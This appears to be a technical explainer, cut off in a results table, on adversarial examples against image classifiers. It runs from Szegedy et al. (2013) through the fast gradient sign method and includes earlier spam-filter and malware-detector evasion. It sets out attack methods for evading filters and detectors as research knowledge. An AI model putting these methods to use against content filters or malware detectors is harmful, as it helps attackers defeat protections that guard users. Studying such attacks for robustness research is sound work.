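# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers: From Szegedy et al. (2013) to Constrained and Interpretable Attacks

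## What an adversarial example is and how a perturbation is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, a person still sees a dog in the altered photograph, but the classifier outputs "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found such images for deep neural networks, the layered models that had recently become the best at recognising objects. The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the altered image and the original.

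*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study adversarial examples: to defend against real attackers, who might want a forbidden picture to pass a content filter; to learn how a system behaves in the worst case; and to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. Some researchers also treat the perturbation as a clue to what the classifier has learned. All of these purposes require an exact definition of a "slight" change to an image.

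### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel holds one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of h × w pixels as a vector of hw numbers, and a colour image as a vector of 3hw.

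Most of the experiments use one of these collections of labelled images:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 values per image.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 × 32 pixels, so 3,072 values.
- ImageNet: larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, which many classifiers take in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

The classifier is a function that turns this list x into one score per class. The scores are called logits, and the label C(x) is the class with the highest logit. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. For a toy classifier with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the first class.

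The loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output for x fits the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y. If the first class is correct, the toy classifier has a loss of 0.41. Swapping the two largest logits raises the loss to 1.41 and makes the predicted label wrong.

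Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside the network, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An entry of 0.5 means that adding 0.01 to the value adds about 0.005 to the loss. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the matching entry of δ. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image in one backward pass through the network, so finding the gradient takes little computation. Because the network is not linear, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss far from x, so many attacks take small steps and recompute the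 gradient after each one.

### Four measures of size

Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, with entries δ₁ to δₙ. The common measures of its size belong to one family, the ℓp norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, which is what the formula tends to as p grows without limit.
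- ℓ0 is the number of entries that are not zero.

Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, though papers often call it one. The ℓp formula is undefined at p = 0 because the exponent 1/p does not exist. More importantly, doubling every entry of a vector must double its norm, but it leaves the count of non-zero entries unchanged. The count also has no useful gradient, because it jumps by one when an entry leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. An attacker who wants to change only a few entries therefore has to find them some other way.

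Because a colour pixel holds three values, ℓ0 can count either changed values or changed pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) counts a pixel once if any of its three channels differs from the original. Carlini and Wagner also count pixels, because they see no meaningful case in which an attacker could alter one colour plane but not another. Ten pixels with all three channels changed count as 10 under one convention and 30 under the other, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which convention each uses.

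Two perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image show how far the measures can disagree. On a scale of 0 to 1, the first moves every value up or down by 8/255, which is eight steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The second turns a single black pixel white, which changes each of its three values by 1.

| Measure | Every value changed by 8/255 | One pixel from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Changed values (ℓ0) | 3,072 | 3 |
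| Changed pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 96 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two perturbations are practically the same size in ℓ2 but look nothing alike. The first is a faint grain over the whole picture, and the second is a white dot on an otherwise unchanged image. The grain is 32 times larger than the dot in ℓ1 and 32 times smaller in ℓ∞. Croce and Hein make the same contrast for real attacks. An attack that minimises ℓ0 doesn't limit how much each chosen pixel changes, so the pixels usually stand out from their surroundings, while ℓ∞ attacks keep each change tiny but have to alter every pixel. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe this progression in *AttackBench*, with perturbations going from sparse to increasingly dense as the norm changes from ℓ0 through ℓ1 and ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

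None of the four measures depends on where the changes fall. Ten changed pixels give the same values whether they are scattered across the image or packed into one small patch. An attacker who wants the changes to form compact regions must therefore add that as a separate requirement.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths also aren't directly comparable between images of different sizes. A change of 4/255 to every value, half the size of the grain in the table, has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on a 224 × 224 colour image. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the root-mean-square change, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. For an MNIST image, which has 784 values, a root-mean-square change of 0.06 is an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

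Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric matches human judgement of similarity perfectly, and they decline to rank the metrics. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that papers regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without examining the choice.

### The perturbation ball

The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x, {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}, normally with the extra condition that all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The centre x is an in-distribution input, meaning one from the same source as the training data, such as an ordinary test image. Only the ℓ2 ball is round; the ℓ∞ ball, for example, is a box, in which each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

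Using the ball assumes that the true label is the same everywhere inside it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the ball as a mechanism for "label propagation", in which points close to a labelled point inherit its label. A researcher can then mark the classifier right or wrong on images that no person has ever looked at. Around a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 of the 256 stored levels, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

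Whether the assumption holds depends on the radius. It fails with ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, because changing each value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, even if the originals belong to different classes. The radii in use are far smaller. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses thresholds from the literature that are meant to preserve the true label of every in-distribution input: 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Both perturbations in the table are well over the ℓ2 threshold, although the grain is exactly at the ℓ∞ one. At these sizes the assumption seems to hold for clear photographs. Critics object instead that closeness in ℓp is a poor model of what people find similar or of what attackers do.

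### Two attack problems and the penalty term

An attacker can put the problem in two ways. A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A fixed-budget attack takes the radius as given and looks for the most damaging change inside the ball:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

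The minimal-perturbation problem gives the length of the smallest successful perturbation for each image, while the fixed-budget problem in effect tells us only whether an adversarial example exists within a chosen radius. If the smallest successful perturbation of an image has an ℓ2 length of 0.4, the ball of radius 0.5 around it contains an adversarial example and the ball of radius 0.3 contains none. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its training method on the fixed-budget version, which remains the common form. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, sets out the same maximisation in nearly identical notation.

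The fixed-budget problem uses the loss in place of classification error because the predicted label changes abruptly and so provides no useful gradient. The loss is a good but imperfect substitute. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, since the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. Below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. Between these values, whether the label is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

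Exact solutions are impractical to compute for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact share of images on which a classifier withstands every perturbation in an ℓp ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks therefore search for adversarial examples, mostly by following gradients. Finding one proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but a failed search may only mean that the attack was weak.

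The constraint in the minimal-perturbation problem is awkward for a gradient method, for the reason just given: the condition C(x + δ) ≠ y is either met or not. The standard way round it is a penalty term, which moves the constraint into the quantity to minimise. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image with a chosen wrong label t. In place of the strict condition C(x + δ) = t they solved

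minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss for t is large when the classifier gives t a low probability, and it shrinks as that probability rises. The constant c sets how much weight the perturbation's size gets relative to this loss. If c is too high, the best solution barely changes the image and the old label remains. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c, narrowing the range each time, and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label to t. Szegedy and colleagues point out that this would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minima above the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

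An attacker can also add a penalty for any other property the perturbation should have, such as smoothness or a small number of changed pixels. Because ℓ0 has no usable gradient, attackers often penalize ℓ1 instead. The ℓ1 penalty pushes small entries towards zero as strongly as large ones, which tends to make the small entries exactly zero.

### Targets, access and success rates

A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong label t, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, and are equivalent in concept to running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases: a wrong label picked at random (average case), the label that turned out easiest to reach (best case), and the hardest label (worst case). Finding the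 worst case takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it would take 999, so they sampled 100 labels and reported the hardest of those as the worst case.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attacks into three kinds. In the first, the attacker sees the probabilities that the classifier returns for each query, and in the second, only the final label. In the third, the attacker gets no output from the classifier but has the training data, and uses it to train a substitute network, then attacks the substitute in the hope that the resulting adversarial examples transfer to the original classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses the term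 "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. It calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

An attack is usually scored by its success rate, the share of attempted images that the classifier mislabels in the way the attacker intended. Papers use different denominators. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the classifier originally labeled correctly. Cinà and colleagues divide by all test images and count those already misclassified as successes at distance zero. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 450 of those, the success rate is 50% (450/900) by the first definition and 55% (550/1,000) by the second.

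A success rate also means little without its radius, because nearly any attack succeeds if the radius is large enough. Minimal-perturbation attacks produce a perturbation length for every image, so one run gives the success rate at all radii. Researchers often summarize these results by the median length, the radius at which half of the attacks succeed.

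## 2013: the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks

Spammers were fooling classifiers about a decade before Szegedy and colleagues attacked a deep network. Security researchers call this evasion, which means altering the inputs to a trained classifier without touching its training data. By 2013 they had a gradient-based evasion method that closely resembles the one Szegedy and colleagues developed independently for images.

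### Evasion of spam filters and malware detectors

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If the total passes a threshold, the filter blocks the message. A spammer who can't remove the sales pitch can still add words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold.

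In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for every change. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. This is a minimal-perturbation attack on words instead of pixels. In one test, naive Bayes missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter designed to anticipate this strategy missed 93, but the spammer in that test did not adapt to the new filter.

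Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked two filters trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers already did it that the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough. The spammer finds these words with a black-box attack that uses only the filter's final label. The spammer first turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, stopping when the label flips to spam. The spammer then adds candidate words to this borderline message, one at a time, and keeps those that get it through.

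Both filters are linear, so a word has the same weight in every message and the same list of good words works for all of them. Nonlinear classifiers looked safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, quotes a 2013 study of a malicious PDF detector by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

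An attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient already gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors, built an attack on this idea. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker solves

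minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application. Starting from x, the attacker computes the gradient of g, takes a small step downhill, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. This is a fixed-budget attack. Biggio and colleagues preferred it to looking for the smallest change because an input that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop: the defender only has to shift the threshold a little.

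The descent can fail by reaching a flat region where the gradient is close to zero, or by drifting to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where g is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples.

They tested the attack on PDF files, representing each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. A nonlinear SVM was somewhat more robust, but the attack beat it too. Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because for many files the gradient was too close to zero for the descent to start. Adding the mimicry term allowed it to start, and evasion became far more successful. Researchers testing image classifiers later also encountered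 defences that appeared to work only because the attack had no usable gradient.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the target classifier's weights. The attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a substitute classifier on the labeled files and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target nearly as often as files made with full knowledge of it, which was an early demonstration of transfer between classifiers.

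Biggio and colleagues also ran a small image experiment. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change in pixel values (the ℓ1 distance) to 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for an MNIST image. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without the mimicry term, but like a mixture of a 3 and a 7 with it.

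### Who discovered what

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013, after Biggio and colleagues had published their evasion paper. NIST says both groups discovered the gradient method independently and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the result for deep image classifiers, which seems fair. In 2024 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, named *Intriguing properties* runner-up for its first Test of Time award, saying the idea had helped start research on both attacks and defences. Biggio and Roli accept that the paper drew enormous interest, but they call it a misconception that the field began with it, and complain that later work on deep networks kept rediscovering what security researchers already knew. They also write that the evasion paper had the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. This is slightly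 wrong, because its digit experiment used a linear classifier and its nonlinear classifiers were malware detectors.

The two groups also started from different questions. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how well a detector holds up against someone trying to evade it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned, by looking for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to see a different background or a differently shaped object, but the changes were almost invisible. This was new, since nothing in the work on spam or PDF files had suggested that a classifier with excellent accuracy on photographs could fail on one that looked unchanged to a person.

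### Single units and random directions

The paper's first finding concerns units, the individual outputs of a layer, and its second concerns adversarial examples. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. If they all showed white flowers, the unit appeared to detect white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that maximise a single unit's activation with those that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x and v is a list of random weights, so that the result is a weighted sum of all the activations. On MNIST, and on ImageNet with the network AlexNet, the images collected for a random direction v seemed to have as much in common as those collected for a single unit. They concluded that the information about meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that single units have no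 special status. However, the evidence was visual inspection, and people are good at finding patterns. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), cited an experiment in which people found themes even in random lists of words, and asked how much meaning they would read into an equally large set of random images.

### The smoothness assumption and the L-BFGS attack

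Looking at the images that activate a unit shows how a network treats pictures from the dataset, but not how it treats the space around them. People assumed that networks were smooth there, meaning that for a small enough radius ε, every image within ε of a training image gets a high probability for the correct class. Many older methods explicitly depend on this assumption. Advocates of deep networks went further, claiming that these networks also generalise to images far away in pixel space, such as the same object from another viewpoint, and took their behaviour close to the training images for granted.

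To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image that the network would classify as a chosen wrong label t. They used the penalty form given earlier, minimising c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) under the box constraint that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

For each value of c, Szegedy et al. ran L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimiser. Plain gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point, while L-BFGS also compares recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and choose better steps. Storing the full curvature estimate for an image of 150,528 values would take about 22.7 billion numbers, so L-BFGS keeps only the last few steps and gradients.

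Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, spell out the search over the constant. They put it on the loss instead, minimising ‖δ‖ + b · L(x + δ, t), so that b corresponds to 1/c and a small b favours a small perturbation. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a tiny b, run L-BFGS, and keep doubling b until the classifier outputs t.
2. Take the interval from 0 to this value. The lower end always fails, because with b = 0 the best perturbation is none at all.
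3. Try the midpoint. If the classifier outputs t, save the perturbation and make the midpoint the new upper end. If not, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the two ends nearly meet, starting each run of L-BFGS from the previous perturbation, and return the last one that worked.

Szegedy and colleagues say they search for the minimum c. Since c multiplies the size of the perturbation, the largest c that still produces a misclassification gives the smallest perturbation, so "minimum" looks like a slip.

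The attack is slow. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 iterations of L-BFGS for each value of b, and every iteration needs at least one gradient, so trying ten values can take 1,500 backward passes through the network for a single image.

### How small the perturbations were

Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The best-known ones are for AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly beside altered versions, all of which it labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Szegedy and colleagues magnified the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print.

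Szegedy et al. repeated the experiment on a network with about a billion weights, which other researchers had trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. They trained a classifier on top of this network to recognise cars, and again found nearly identical, altered versions of car pictures that the classifier no longer recognised.

The measurements are more systematic for MNIST. The table gives the average root-mean-square change that reduced each classifier's accuracy on the training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

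| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

These averages are upper bounds on the true minimum, since L-BFGS may miss a smaller perturbation. The linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with hidden layers, so depth can't be the whole cause. The linear classifier that was hardest to fool also mislabelled a fifth of the ordinary test images.

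To test whether any change of this size would reduce accuracy as much, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network with hidden layers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 4% to 5% of the images. At a standard deviation of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%, whereas adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced it to 0%.

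Geometry explains much of the gap. On an image of 784 values, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, but this length is spread over all 784 dimensions, so the noise typically moves the image by about 1 along any one direction fixed in advance. An adversarial perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 0.06 has a length of only 1.7, but all of it lies in a direction chosen for its effect on the label. It therefore moves the image further in that direction than the noise typically does.

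### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested each MNIST classifier on the adversarial examples made for the others, to check whether the search for these examples had only exploited accidents in one network's weights. If it had, the other networks should label the altered images correctly.

The results varied widely. Examples made for the network with 200 units per layer fooled the one with 100 units 20.3% of the time, while the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered training images, so the perturbations caused all of these errors. The rates for the linear classifiers look higher, but they include the classifiers' ordinary errors. The most heavily penalised one misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network and 21.2% of the unaltered images. Examples made for this same linear classifier produced the highest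 error rates in the networks with hidden layers, 47% and 48%, but their perturbations were more than twice the usual size.

All of these classifiers had learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared weaknesses. For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. In the table below, A1 and A2 have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, but A1 learned from the first half and A2 from the second. B1 also learned from the first half, but has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The entries are error rates on altered test images.

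| Altered images | A1 | B1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A1 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B1 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for A2 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A1, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B1, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for A2, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

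At their original size, the examples transferred only weakly to a network trained on the other half of the training data. Those made for A1 caused 5.9% error on A2, less than four percentage points above its usual rate. Weak transfer would be expected from minimal perturbations, because they stop just past the boundary of the network they were made for and don't reach the other network's boundary if it lies slightly further out.

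Szegedy and colleagues then kept the direction of each perturbation and increased its size to 0.1. The error on A2 jumped to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks had no training image in common, so they must have learned something similar about which directions change a label. The training data still mattered, since enlarged examples transferred almost perfectly between A1 and B1, which shared it. (Szegedy and colleagues put the enlargement at 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. Their printed formula also gives an ℓ2 length of 0.1, where a root-mean-square change of 0.1 would be a length of 2.8.)

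Biggio and colleagues had already transferred attacks between classifiers trained on different data, but mostly with a substitute trained on labels assigned by the target. Szegedy and colleagues trained none of their networks on another's outputs, which makes the transfer between them more surprising. However, the evidence comes from a few small networks and one dataset of digits, and the paper gives no transfer figures for AlexNet.

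### The Lipschitz bounds

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the weights themselves. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can magnify a change in its input. For layer k of a network, it is a number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + δ)‖ ≤ Lₖ ‖δ‖ for all x and δ

If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. The product of the constants for all layers is therefore a valid constant L for the whole network.

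Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a matrix W, add a constant and set negative results to zero. Adding a constant doesn't affect the difference between two vectors, and setting negative values to zero can't increase it. The layer therefore magnifies a change in its input by at most the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small region, can't magnify a change either. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product of these bounds is about 793,000.

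This number is only an upper limit, and the true magnification may be far lower. Suppose the first layer of a toy network doubles one number and divides another by ten, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together multiply both numbers by 0.2. A change can reach the product of the bounds only if it leaves every layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

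A small bound L would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the label. A perturbation δ can change the difference between two logits by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. If the correct class leads by 5 and L is 1, no perturbation with ℓ2 length below 3.5 can change the label. With AlexNet's bound of 793,000, the same lead rules out a label change only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0000045, which is useless in practice. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, though they did not try it.

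Shalizi did not find the analysis persuasive as an explanation, because the Lipschitz constant is a global property. It covers all possible inputs, including images that look like nothing at all, so even a large true value would not show that the network is unstable near real photographs.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adding adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels might repair any weak spots they reveal in a network. Szegedy and colleagues compared this with hard-negative mining, an established computer vision practice of finding examples that the model gets badly wrong and giving them more weight. They tried adversarial training on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Throughout training, they mixed in a pool of adversarial examples and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones made for the current weights.

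The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reaches 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The gain over dropout is roughly ten of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The method helped only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results. Perturbing the higher layers seemed more useful than perturbing the image.

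These figures are for ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the network had become harder to fool, and Shalizi wondered whether the training merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls the procedure impractical because it needs a computationally intensive optimisation inside the training loop. Adversarial training became a serious defence only later, with faster attacks and a fixed limit on perturbation size.

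### Rare but dense "pockets"

Szegedy and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction in a network that generalises well to new images but is confused by others that look the same. They suggested that adversarial examples have an extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in a test set, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so there is one close to virtually every test image. They described these examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

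Between any two real numbers there is a rational one, but a real number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this to describe a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. It would pass any random test perfectly, even though each test number has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it. In principle, then, a classifier can have high test accuracy and still have adversarial examples everywhere. Tanay and Griffin then ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule and how the pockets of adversarial examples would form.

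The comparison can't be literally true of these networks, because their logits change continuously with the image. An image that the network labels correctly by a clear margin therefore has a small region around it where the label stays correct. The same holds for an adversarial example that is wrong by a clear margin, so neither kind of image can occur only as isolated points. The adversarial examples could still lie in very small pockets, and Tabacof and Valle tested this looser version of the idea. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to them, 100 times at each noise level. If the pockets were tiny, a little noise should have restored the correct label, but it took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to escape the wrong labels completely. The unaltered images kept their labels more reliably under noise, so the adversarial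 regions are sizeable but less stable than the regions around real images.

Szegedy and colleagues offered the pockets only as a possible explanation. They wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and that their Lipschitz bounds were not meant to explain why the same altered images fool networks with different architectures or training data. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pocket explanation because of this transfer, since separately trained networks would be unlikely to have pockets in exactly the same places. They proposed instead that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

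## 2014 to 2017: the linear explanation and the search for the smallest perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples if the input has many values.

### Many small changes, one large shift

Let the score be w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, positive for one class and negative for the other. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative:

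η = ε · sign(w)

Each value then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the weights average m in absolute value, the shift equals εmn, which grows with the number of values n.

For a linear model with weights of 2, −1 and 3 and ε = 0.1, the perturbation that raises the score most is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which adds 0.6. If the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have an average absolute value of 0.1 and ε is 8/255, the score can rise by 9.6. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same average and the same ε allow a rise of 472, although each value still changes by at most 8/255.

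Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.1 and each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only 0.17, which is consistent with the noise tests of 2013.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography". A linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. A unit that sets negative values to zero, as in AlexNet, is linear on each side of zero.

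### The fast gradient sign method

If the loss is nearly linear around an image x, its gradient there plays the part of the weights:

L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + η · ∇ₓL(x, y)

The reasoning for the linear score then gives the most damaging change of size ε directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, a fixed-budget attack under ℓ∞. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas the L-BFGS attack can need more than a thousand. It gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation for a deep network. How well it works on deep networks therefore tests the linear explanation.

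The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about one step of an 8-bit image, so the two pictures look identical.

The method also worked on whole test sets. In the table, a maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a class a high score only near a stored centre, which makes it strongly nonlinear.

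| Classifier | Data and ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
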